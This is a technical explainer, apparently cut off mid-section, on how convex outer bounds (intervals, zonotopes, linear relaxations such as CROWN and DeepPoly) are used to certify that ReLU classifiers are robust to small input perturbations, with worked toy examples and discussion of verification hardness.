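# Convex outer bounds for certifying neural network robustness

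## Perturbed inputs, reachable outputs and decision boundaries

A convex outer bound is a convex set that contains every output a neural network can produce from a stated range of inputs. Researchers use these sets to prove that a classifier is robust at a given input, meaning that no small change to the input changes the predicted class. The outputs the network can produce tend to form a complicated shape, which no known method can search quickly in the worst case. A certifier, a program that tries to prove robustness, therefore encloses these outputs in a larger, simpler set. If the predicted class is the same everywhere in the larger set, it is the same for every output the network can produce.

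Interest in such proofs comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network go wrong. Mądry and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness*, show a photograph that a network labels "pig" with 91% confidence. When they add a pattern of noise multiplied by 0.005, the network labels the result "airliner" with 99% confidence. They found the pattern by searching for the pixel changes that most increase the network's error.

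### Logits, margins and decision boundaries

Each layer of a ReLU network forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and adds a constant to each sum. It then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(0, v), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a ReLU active in the first case and inactive in the second. In any region of inputs where no ReLU switches between the two, each output of the network is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The whole function is therefore made of flat pieces that meet where a ReLU switches.

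The last layer usually has no ReLU. It gives one score per class, the logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. Write z_j(x) for the logit of class j at input x, and y for the class that the network predicts at the original, unaltered input. The margin against a rival class j is

m_j(x) = z_y(x) − z_j(x).

The prediction stays the same as long as every margin is positive. A classifier with ten classes has nine margins to check. The decision boundary consists of the points where two classes tie for the highest logit. In logit space, ties between two classes lie on a flat surface because z_y = z_j is a linear equation. The boundary is usually bent in input space because the function from inputs to logits is nonlinear.

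### The allowed perturbations

"No small change" means nothing until someone says which changes count as small. The usual choice, which Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, adopt, is the ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") ball of radius ε around the input x:

B_ε(x) = { x′ : |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }.

Each coordinate may change by up to ε, and all may change at once. With two inputs, the ball is a square of side 2ε. For an image, it contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. A network is robust at x, for this ε, if every margin m_j(x′) is positive at every x′ in the ball.

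The ball is a convenient but rough approximation of the inputs that look the same to a person. Mądry and Kolter point out that rotating and shifting a picture is enough to fool strong vision models, and a rotation can change many pixels by far more than ε. Robustness also differs from accuracy, because a network can be robust at an input it misclassifies, in which case it gives the same wrong label throughout the ball.

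### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two classes, A and B. Class A has a constant logit T. Class B has the logit max(x₁, x₂). Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, write this maximum with a single ReLU, as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). When x₁ is the larger input, the ReLU supplies the missing difference, and otherwise it adds nothing. If x₂ is never negative, then x₂ = ReLU(x₂), and the network becomes

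z_A = T,  z_B = ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Let the original input be the centre point (0.5, 0.5) and let ε be 0.5, so the allowed inputs fill the square in which x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1. Set T = 1.25. At the centre, class B has a logit of 0.5, so the network predicts A with a margin of 0.75. The logit of B reaches its maximum over the square, 1, wherever either input equals 1. The smallest margin is therefore T − 1 = 0.25, which is positive, so the network is robust on the square.

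With T = 0.9, the network would still predict A at the centre, by a margin of 0.4, but it would predict B at the input (1, 0.5), by a margin of 0.1, which would make that input an adversarial example.

The decision boundary for T = 1.25 has the bend mentioned above. Among non-negative inputs, it follows the line x₁ = 1.25 up to the point (1.25, 1.25), turns at a right angle, and runs back along x₂ = 1.25. Its distance from the square is 0.25. In logit space, it is the straight line z_A = z_B.

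On the square, the input to ReLU(x₂) runs from 0 to 1, so that ReLU always returns its input unchanged. The input to ReLU(x₁ − x₂) runs from −1 to 1. A ReLU like this, whose input can be negative or positive depending on the point in the square, is called an unstable neuron. Unstable neurons cause nearly all the difficulty in certification.

### The reachable set

The reachable set is the set of all logit vectors that the network produces from inputs in the ball. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, call it the adversarial polytope. In the two-input example it is a line segment, because z_A stays at 1.25 while z_B takes every value from 0 to 1. The network is robust exactly when the whole set is on the predicted class's side of every decision boundary.

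A set is convex if, for any two of its points, it also contains the straight segment between them. A disc is convex and a star is not. The line segment in the example happens to be convex, but a larger network's output set rarely is. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, note that the output set is generally non-convex even when the input set is convex. Weighted sums preserve convexity because they map straight segments to straight segments. The ReLU can make the set non-convex by flattening part of it onto an axis.

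Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give a case that one can follow with a pencil. Both inputs range over [−1, 1], and a single layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5),  u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The input (−1, −1) gives (2, 0), because the second sum is −1 and the ReLU raises it to 0. The input (−1, 1) gives (0, 2) in the same way. No input produces their midpoint, (1, 1), because when both ReLUs are active, the x₂ terms cancel and u₁ + u₂ = −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. The reachable set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments along the axes from the triangle to (2, 0) and (0, 2).

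Convexity makes the worst margin easier to find. If a convex set has straight edges or flat faces, finding the smallest margin on it is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently even with many variables. On any convex set, if no small step from a point reduces the margin, that point has the smallest margin in the whole set. A search over a non-convex set can stop at the tip of one spike and miss a smaller margin at another.

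The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. For the triangle with spikes, the hull is the full triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The hull has an area of 2 and the reachable set has an area of 0.5, so the layer cannot reach three quarters of the hull.

A margin is a linear function of the logits, so its minimum over the reachable set equals its minimum over that set's convex hull. Computing the hull is therefore as hard as finding the exact minimum. Certifiers instead use an enclosing set, a convex set that contains the whole reachable set and may be larger than the hull.

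### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An attack tests robustness with relatively little computation by searching the ball for an input that the network misclassifies. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how the error changes with each coordinate and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that increases the error, all in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the point back into the ball whenever it leaves. If either method finds a misclassified input, the network is not robust in that ball, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input.

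If the attack finds no misclassified input, one may still exist. Wong and Kolter trained a network in the ordinary way on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it misclassified 1.07% of unaltered test images. With ε = 0.1, FGSM raised the error to 50.01%, and PGD raised it to 81.68%. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have wrongly counted at least 31% of all test images as safe, and a stronger attack than PGD might raise the error further.

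Raghunathan and colleagues recall that defensive distillation and training on FGSM examples both looked successful until other researchers devised stronger attacks. Part of the reason is that a defence can make the gradient misleading without removing the errors. If training makes the network's output curve sharply near each training point, the gradient at that point is a poor guide to the rest of the ball, and an attack that follows it goes the wrong way. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, concludes that an attack is only a search procedure, and a search can miss. The true minimum of the margin may be lower than any value an attack finds, so a proof needs a lower bound on the margin.

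### Why exact search is hard

A certifier is sound if it never certifies a network that is not robust, and complete if it always reaches the right answer given enough time. A method that always returned "don't know" would be sound but useless, so the question is how close to complete a sound certifier can get with limited computation.

In principle, a sound and complete method can check every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. Within one combination the network is linear, so a linear program finds the worst margin there. The two-input example has one unstable neuron and hence two cases. The logit of B is x₁ if x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ if x₁ < x₂. Both are at most 1, which settles the example.

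But a network with n ReLUs can have 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues worked on prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each had 300 ReLUs, and 2³⁰⁰ cases are far too many to enumerate. Their solver still proved several properties of these networks, because many of the ReLUs turned out not to matter and it split into cases only when it had to. But Raghunathan and colleagues reported in 2018 that exact methods could take several hours or more for a single input, even on networks with a few hundred hidden units.

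Almost certainly, no algorithm can avoid the explosion in every case. Katz and colleagues stated that the problem is NP-complete. Nobody has a fast general method for any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). They also showed that the problem stays hard with a single hidden layer and a single output.

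The construction turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each of which holds if at least one of three statements about the variables is true. Each variable becomes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1. The network sums |xᵢ − ½| over all the variables, using two ReLUs for each, and subtracts a penalty for each clause. Each |xᵢ − ½| is at most ½, and equals ½ only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. With such inputs, a clause's penalty is zero only if the clause holds. The output can therefore reach n/2 if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for deciding which outputs are reachable would also be a fast way to solve every puzzle of this kind.

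Verification time grows with both the number of inputs and the number of layers. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, consider networks with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer. Such a network can have on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) flat pieces, and the brute-force algorithm visits them all. They proved that this algorithm is essentially the best possible, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. For MNIST images, the d in the exponent is 784, the number of pixels.

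Exact verification can stay hard even when a network's weights are not precisely tuned. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) adds random noise, with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), to every weight and constant. It proves that no sound and complete method can then be fast on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly, which few researchers expect. The proof encodes logic puzzles as networks so that the gap in output between a solvable puzzle and one far from solvable grows in proportion to the number of clauses, m. The noise then changes the right answer with probability at most e^(−m/8).

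These theorems all concern the worst network an adversary could design. They do not establish how hard ordinary trained networks are to certify, which is an empirical question.

### Origins of the convex approach

Convex bounds were first used in this field to speed up exact search. In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Ehlers (2017) relaxed each ReLU, replacing its exact constraint with a looser convex one that keeps every true point (here a triangle around the ReLU's graph). A linear program over the relaxed network could then rule out many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs before the exact solver had to try them. Wong and Kolter, whose work first circulated in 2017, and Raghunathan and colleagues, who worked at the same time, dropped the exact search and used the convex bound itself as the certificate. Both teams also trained networks to improve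 the bound. Raghunathan and colleagues handled networks with one hidden layer by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. They produced an MNIST classifier for which no attack with ε = 0.1 can push the test error above 35%. Wong and Kolter kept the triangles and the linear program, which also work for deep networks, and lowered the guaranteed limit on test error to 5.82%.

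## The test: does the enclosing set stay on one side of the boundary?

Raghunathan et al. and Wong and Kolter compute different enclosing sets, but both then check whether a rival class has the highest logit at any point in the set.

### The pass condition

Call the reachable set R and the enclosing set C. For each rival class j, the certifier looks for the smallest margin anywhere in C. The network passes if that margin is positive for every rival:

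min { z_y − z_j : z in C } > 0  for every j ≠ y.

If every point of C has a positive margin, then so does every point of R, and no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. In Wong and Kolter's version, each minimisation is a linear program.

In the two-input network with T = 1.25, the reachable set is the segment on which z_A = 1.25 and z_B runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a certifier can show only that z_B never exceeds 1.2. Its enclosing set is then a longer segment, ending at z_B = 1.2, where the margin is 0.05. The network still passes, even though the certifier has underestimated the true smallest margin, which is 0.25.

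A certifier needs only one number per rival, b_j, such that the margin against j never falls below b_j. The logit vectors with z_y − z_j ≥ b_j for every j form a convex set that contains R, so these bounds define an enclosing set without the certifier having to build C as an explicit shape. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes the task as finding sound lower bounds on the vector of differences between one class's logit and all the logits. One entry compares the class with itself and is always 0, so the check has to skip it. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes a common way to get each bound. The certifier finds a linear function of the input that stays at or below the margin throughout the ball, and then minimises that function, which is easy.

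### One half-space per rival

For each rival class j, the inequality z_y > z_j defines a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat surface. The network predicts y where all of these inequalities hold. With K classes, the region for class y is an intersection of K − 1 half-spaces, and the test needs K − 1 minimisations, one for each rival.

Anderson and colleagues write the region as a matrix inequality with one row per class. Each rival's row has +1 in the rival's column and −1 in the defended class's column. With different rows, the same test covers any fixed set of linear limits on the outputs. For example, a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part might have to keep its answer within a stated range, which takes two half-spaces to describe.

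The test must cover every rival class, not only the one that comes second at the original input. Suppose three classes have logits 5, 4 and 2 there, and perturbations move only the third logit, anywhere between −1.5 and 5.5. The margin against the runner-up stays at 1, but the margin against the third class drops from 3 to −0.5 when the third logit reaches 5.5. C may cross the surface where two rivals tie, because the prediction does not depend on which of them is ahead.

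Running the test in input space would be harder, because each boundary there is flat only within a region where no ReLU switches, whereas in logit space it is flat everywhere. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) also works with K − 1 boundaries per class, but in input space. One of its certificates guarantees the smallest of the distances from the input to each flat boundary and to the nearest edge of the input's region. In the two-input network, the centre (0.5, 0.5) is exactly where ReLU(x₁ − x₂) switches, so the guaranteed distance is 0, although the real boundary is 0.75 away.

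### A pass is a proof, but a crossing proves nothing

Since C contains R, the smallest margin over C is at most the smallest margin over R. If the margin over C is positive, the true one is too. If it is negative, the true one could have either sign. The two-input network shows both cases:

| T | Certifier's upper limit on z_B | Smallest margin over C | True smallest margin | Result of the test |
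|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | robustness proved |
| 1.25 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | inconclusive |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | −0.15 | −0.1 | inconclusive |

Only the network with T = 0.9 is not robust, yet its result is closer to zero than the −0.25 for one of the robust networks. How far C extends past the boundary therefore does not reliably indicate whether the network has a real error.

To show that a network is not robust, someone has to produce an input that the network misclassifies. The rules of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, reflect this. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that when two tools disagreed, the one that claimed a violation had to supply an input that the organisers could run. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing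 for "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong answer.

Published error rates usually count undecided cases as errors. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) gave an exact solver ten minutes per test image and fell back on a linear-programming relaxation when time ran out. If the relaxation also failed to verify the image, they counted it as attackable. Their verified error rates may therefore be higher than the true rates, but not lower.

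Wong and Kolter also apply the test to images that arrive after training, which someone may already have altered. If the test passes around an image, every image within ε of it gets the same label. This includes the original if the alteration was within ε, so such an alteration did not change the prediction. If the test fails, the system flags the image. The system misses no adversarial example within ε, but it also flags some harmless images, either because the boundary is close or because the enclosing set is too large.

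### Ties

A margin of exactly zero means that two classes share the highest logit, and authors differ on whether such a tie counts as robust. Wong and Kolter require positive margins, and *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) requires the correct class alone to have the highest logit, so both exclude ties. Anderson and colleagues accept ties because they require only z_j ≤ z_y.

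With T = 1, the two-input network has a smallest margin of 0, at inputs such as (1, 0.5), so it meets the non-strict definition but not the strict one. At those inputs, a program that breaks ties by taking the first class on its list would return A if A came first and B otherwise. The strict definition is safer unless one knows how the deployed software breaks ties, and it excludes very little, since a margin of exactly zero is rare in a trained network.

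VNN-LIB, a standard file format for verification queries, lets whoever writes the query decide whether a tie counts as a failure. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as a list of assertions, and the verification tool must determine whether any input satisfies all of them. The assertions describe a failure, so the tool proves the property by proving that no such input exists. If output 0 belongs to the predicted class, the assertion "output 0 ≤ output 1" makes a tie a counterexample, while "output 0 < output 1" does not.

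Near-ties cause more trouble in practice because rounding can make two programs compute slightly different logits for the same input. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then prove the original property, another could refute a slightly loosened version, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample had to meet the conditions exactly to overturn another tool's proof. A tool still received full points for a counterexample whose input was allowed and whose outputs missed the conditions by no more than 0.0001.

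### Two meanings of leaving the boundary unaltered

The phrase "the enclosure leaves the decision boundary unaltered" is ambiguous. It can mean that C does not cross the boundary, which is the condition for passing the test. It can also mean that computing C does not change the network and so does not move the boundary, which is true whether or not the test passes.

The certifier relaxes the ReLUs only in its own calculation, so the network keeps its exact ReLUs and weights. For T = 1.25, the boundary in input space has its corner at (1.25, 1.25) whether the certifier limits z_B to 1.2 or to 1.5. Tightening the limit from 1.5 to 1.2 turns an inconclusive result into a proof but doesn't change how robust the network is.

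Randomised smoothing, as Dimitrov and colleagues explain, certifies a new classifier g built from the network f. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to predict when random Gaussian noise is added to x. The guarantee is that, with a chosen probability, g gives the same answer everywhere within some distance of x. Because the boundary of g generally differs from that of f, anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy g, whereas a convex outer bound certifies f itself. Training f to pass the test changes its weights and so moves its boundary, but each certificate applies to the weights at the time the certifier runs.

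### The hull of the outputs costs nothing

Filling in a non-convex set adds points that the network cannot produce. These points cannot change the test's result if the filled-in set is the exact convex hull of the final outputs.

Any point p in the hull of R is a weighted average of points in R:

p = λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + … + λₙsₙ,

where the weights λᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. The margin m is linear, so the margin of the average is the average of the margins:

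m(p) = λ₁m(s₁) + λ₂m(s₂) + … + λₙm(sₙ).

An average is never below the smallest of the numbers averaged, so m(p) is at least the smallest margin in R. The hull also contains R, so its smallest margin cannot be higher than R's, and the two smallest margins are therefore equal.

For an example, take a network with one input t between −2 and 2, and the logits

z_y = 3 + ReLU(t),  z_j = ReLU(−t).

As t increases, the output moves from (3, 2) to (3, 0) and then to (5, 0), tracing an L. The smallest margin on this path is 1, at (3, 2). The hull is the solid triangle with these three corners. It contains unreachable points such as (4, 1), where the margin is 3, but its smallest margin is also 1, at the same corner. The test therefore gives the same answer for the triangle, which has an area of 2, as for the L, which has no area.

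The test on the exact hull would therefore be sound and complete. If the hull touches or crosses the boundary, so does some real output. The test can be inconclusive on a robust network only when C is larger than the hull. C is usually larger because certifiers relax the ReLUs in the hidden layers. The argument fails there because the layers that follow are not linear.

### Bounding margins instead of logits

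A certifier can also lose precision at the last step by bounding each logit separately. Suppose the logits are z_y = t + 1 and z_j = t, with t anywhere between 0 and 2. The margin z_y − z_j is always 1, but z_y ranges from 1 to 3 and z_j from 0 to 2, so the ranges overlap. The simplest test that Gowal and colleagues describe subtracts the highest value of z_j from the lowest value of z_y, which gives 1 − 2 = −1, so the result is inconclusive.

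The two ranges form a square in logit space. The one corner that fails the test, (1, 2), would require t to be 0 and 2 at once. The reachable set is only a diagonal of the square, and it runs parallel to the decision boundary at a constant margin.

The remedy is to subtract before bounding. Write h for the vector of values that enter the last layer, w_y and w_j for the weights of the two logits, and β_y and β_j for their constants. The margin is

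m_j = (w_y − w_j) · h + (β_y − β_j).

Gowal and colleagues bound this single expression, which merges the last layer with the margin. In the example, both weights on t equal 1, so the t terms cancel, leaving the exact margin of 1. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) merges the logit differences into the last layer in the same way.

The cost of skipping this step is easy to work out. Suppose the certifier has enclosed each hᵢ in an interval that extends rᵢ to either side of its midpoint. Bounding the margin directly subtracts |w_yi − w_ji| rᵢ from the margin at the midpoints, for each i. Bounding the logits separately subtracts (|w_yi| + |w_ji|) rᵢ. When the two weights have opposite signs, or one of them is zero, these amounts are equal. When the weights have the same sign, separate bounds lose an extra

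2 min(|w_yi|, |w_ji|) rᵢ.

In the example, this is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, which is the gap between −1 and 1. The problem does not arise in the two-input network because z_A is constant and has no weights to cancel.

A box is a good enough outer bound at the output if its coordinates are the margins, which are the differences between logits. Mao and colleagues proved in 2023 that a continuous classifier is robust, with a single winning class, if and only if the smallest box around its vector of margins lies entirely on the safe side of the decision boundaries. The box's sides are parallel to those boundaries and each touches the reachable set, so the box is exact in the directions that determine the class. Finding this box is intractable for ReLU networks in general because it requires finding the exact worst margins. Boxes around the logits themselves sometimes suffice. In a small two-class example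 from the same paper, the true smallest margin is 0.3, and the smallest box around the two logits is enough to prove robustness. Intervals computed layer by layer give a lower bound of −0.6, which is too loose to prove it.

### When the safe region is not convex

The hull argument relies on the safe region being convex, as an intersection of half-spaces always is. Some requirements have a different shape. Suppose a network gives two scores and is safe as long as at least one of them is positive. Let it have one input t between −3 and 3, and the scores

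s₁ = 1 − ReLU(t),  s₂ = 1 − ReLU(−t).

The output moves from (1, −2) to (1, 1) and then to (−2, 1). Every point on this path is safe, because s₁ is 1 along the first segment and s₂ is 1 along the second. But the midpoint of the two ends is (−0.5, −0.5), where both scores are negative. Every convex set that contains the path also contains this point, so no convex enclosure of the two scores can prove that this network is safe.

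An object-detection benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 has this form. The network, a reduced version of YOLOv2, divides an image into 13 × 13 cells and proposes five bounding boxes for each, 845 in all. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the property holds if, under every allowed perturbation, at least one box still identifies the object with a confidence above a preset threshold. It need not be the same box for every perturbation. The requirement that a classifier never predict class j also has this form. It is satisfied wherever some other logit is higher than z_j, and with three or more classes that region is not convex.

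A robust classifier fails if any rival class scores as high as y. The certifier can rule out the rivals one at a time, so K − 1 separate minimisations are enough. The detector fails only if every box misses the object at once. Proving that one particular box never misses would be enough, but there may be no such box. In the two-score network, for example, each score becomes negative for some t.

One way around this is to compute the quantity of interest inside the network. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) notes that most earlier work assumed linear requirements, and extends the method to any requirement with an efficiently computable convex relaxation. A power-grid benchmark in VNN-COMP uses a similar approach. Its requirements involve sines and cosines, which the file format cannot express, so its designers added network layers that calculate how far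 each physical limit is exceeded.

For the two scores, the added output would be max(s₁, s₂) = s₂ + ReLU(s₁ − s₂), which equals 1 for every t. The final test is then linear again, and the hull of the new output is the single number 1. But the difficulty moves to an earlier layer. If the certifier replaces each of the two original ReLUs with its triangle, it allows both to return 1.5 at t = 0. Both scores are then −0.5, and so is their maximum. Splitting the range of t at 0 solves the problem, because s₁ is 1 throughout the lower half and s₂ is 1 throughout the upper half.

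## Choosing a convex shape: intervals, zonotopes and triangles

A certifier builds its enclosing set one layer at a time. It starts with the ball of allowed inputs, encloses the first layer's possible outputs, uses that enclosure as the second layer's input set, and continues to the logits. If no step omits a value that the network can produce, the final set contains the whole reachable set.

Many of these steps lose no precision. The weighted sums and constants of a layer form an affine map. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) point out in *PRIMA* that an affine map turns one convex polyhedron (a convex set with flat faces) into another, so a certifier can apply the map exactly. A stable ReLU, one that is always active or always inactive in the ball, also loses no precision. Precision is lost at unstable neurons, where the ReLU's graph has a bend that a convex set has to fill in. Intervals,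 however, also lose precision in the affine maps.

In the two-input network, the first affine map takes (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₁ − x₂). It turns the square of inputs into a parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1). The first coordinate enters the stable ReLU and the second enters the unstable one.

From here on, v is the input to an unstable ReLU and h = ReLU(v) is its output. The certifier has already computed bounds l ≤ v ≤ u, with l < 0 < u.

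### Intervals

The simplest enclosure stores only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron, which makes it a box with sides parallel to the axes. For an unstable ReLU, the output h satisfies 0 ≤ h ≤ u, where u is the upper bound on the input. As with ReLU, the output bounds for any other increasing activation function come from applying the function to both ends of the input range.

For an affine map with weights W and constants b, Gowal and colleagues work with the midpoint μ and the half-width r of each range, and compute

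μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. That takes two matrix multiplications per layer, so bounding a network costs about as much as running it twice.

In the two-input network, ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) each lie between 0 and 1. Adding their upper limits gives an upper bound of 2 on z_B, although the true maximum is 1. To reach 2, x₂ would have to be 1 in the first ReLU and 0 in the second. A box cannot rule this out because it stores no relation between neurons.

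The same loss occurs where every ReLU is stable. Suppose one layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, the next computes the sum and difference of those two, and large constants keep every ReLU active. Apart from the constants, the two layers together double each input, since (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. The ranges should therefore double, but interval arithmetic doubles them at each layer, quadrupling them over the pair. After ten such layers, the ranges are 32 times as wide as they should be. Every other shape in this section would bound the network exactly, because the network is linear throughout the ball.

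Intervals are used despite their looseness because they are fast to compute. Speed matters in certified training, which trains a network to be easy to certify and has to compute bounds at every step. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes intervals as the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training. Gowal and colleagues found that interval bounds can be quite weak for networks in general, but that a network can adapt to them during training. On a network trained in the ordinary way, intervals are mainly useful as a quick first pass.

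### Zonotopes

A zonotope records some of the relations between neurons. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, define one by a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₙ, called generators. Its points are

c + e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + … + eₙgₙ,  with each eᵢ anywhere between −1 and 1.

A box is the special case in which each generator runs along its own axis. For the two-input network, the square of inputs is

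x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁,  x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂.

The certifier applies an affine map exactly by multiplying the centre and every generator by W, then adding b to the centre. To find a coordinate's range, it sums the absolute values of that coordinate's coefficients, then subtracts the sum from the centre for the lower bound and adds it for the upper bound. Here x₁ − x₂ = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂, which ranges from −1 to 1.

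At an unstable ReLU, the certifier replaces the bent graph with a parallelogram. *PaRoT* (2020) derives the parallelogram of least area around any convex or concave activation function f. Its slope is that of the straight line joining the two ends of the graph, (f(u) − f(l))/(u − l). For a ReLU this slope is λ = u/(u − l), and the rule becomes

h = λv + δ + δe_new,  where δ = −lu / (2(u − l)).

The fresh variable e_new also lies between −1 and 1 and stands for the unknown error. Each unstable neuron adds one such variable.

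In the example, λ is 0.5 and δ is 0.25, so

h = 0.25 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃,

z_B = x₂ + h = 0.75 + 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃.

The largest possible value is 1.5. This is tighter than the interval bound because e₂ has coefficient 0.5 in x₂ and −0.25 in h, so half of its contribution cancels.

The height of the parallelogram matters as much as its slope. Athavale and colleagues work through a similar network, with the output ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), on the same square of inputs. For the unstable ReLU, they use 0.5 + 0.5e₃ where the least-area rule has 0.25 + 0.25e₃. Their choice is sound, but it gives an output range of 0 to 3, the same as intervals give. The least-area rule gives 0 to 2.5, and the true range is 0 to 2.

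A parallelogram can also give a looser lower bound than a box. When v is −1, the ReLU returns 0, but the parallelogram extends from −0.5 to 0. A certifier that needs a lower bound on h alone therefore gets −0.5 from the zonotope and 0 from the interval. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) combines zonotopes with boxes. If a box cuts off part of the zonotope entering a ReLU layer, the paper's rule produces a strictly smaller output zonotope than DeepZ, the standard method.

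The amount of computation depends on the number of generators. An MNIST image starts with 784, one per pixel, and each unstable neuron adds another. Every later layer has to multiply all the generators accumulated so far. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) mentions heuristics that limit the number of generators, which saves time but loosens the bounds.

The final test takes little computation. The margin is one logit minus another, so it is a sum of the same kind as each logit, and any terms the two share cancel, even those from early layers. Zonotopes suit cases where intervals lose too much precision by not tracking these shared terms and the certifier should run without an optimisation solver.

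### One line below and one above

CROWN and DeepPoly, two widely used methods, bound each unstable ReLU between two straight lines:

αv ≤ h ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1. According to *CNN-Cert* (2018), the earlier method Fast-Lin gives both lines the same slope, while CROWN lets them differ. When the slopes are equal, the lines enclose the same parallelogram as the zonotope rule. The fast version of Wong and Kolter's bound also uses equal slopes, and Jordan and colleagues proved that this version gives every neuron exactly the same range as DeepZ.

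The certifier then works backwards from the margin. Where a ReLU's output has a positive coefficient, it substitutes the lower line, and where the coefficient is negative, it substitutes the upper one. What remains is a linear function of the previous layer, and repeating the step leads back to the input. In the two-input network the margin is T − x₂ − h. The coefficient of h is negative, so the upper line applies:

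m ≥ T − x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = T − 0.5 − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂.

The smallest value on the square is T − 1.5, at (1, 1), so the bound on z_B is again 1.5.

According to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026), verifiers bound each activation function with only two lines because substitution is then much faster than a linear-programming solver and, under mild conditions, gives the same answer. The verifier still needs l and u for every neuron, which it gets by running the same procedure on the earlier layers, so the running time grows with the square of the number of layers.

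The slope α of the lower line still has to be chosen. The area between the lines is smallest with α = 1 if u > −l, and with α = 0 if u < −l. But the smallest area need not give the best bound on a particular margin. For a ReLU h = max(0, v) with v in [−1, 1], if the margin contains h alone, α = 0 gives the lower bound 0 and α = 1 gives −1. If it contains h − v instead, α = 0 gives −1 and α = 1 gives 0. α-CROWN therefore optimizes the slopes with gradient steps. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best slopes make the lower bound on any weighted sum of one layer's ReLUs exact, provided that each ReLU's input can vary over its range independently of the others.

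*CNN-Cert* reports that its two-line bounds take about as much computation as running the network, and that its method ran up to 366 times as fast as one based on linear programming. According to the textbook, researchers had applied layer-by-layer enclosures to networks with up to a million neurons and more than thirty layers by 2021. α-CROWN is the basis of the tool that won VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2025. Two lines per neuron are the natural starting point for a network that wasn't trained with certification in mind.

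### The triangle

The third rule keeps both extreme lower lines, α = 0 and α = 1, at once:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ v,  h ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

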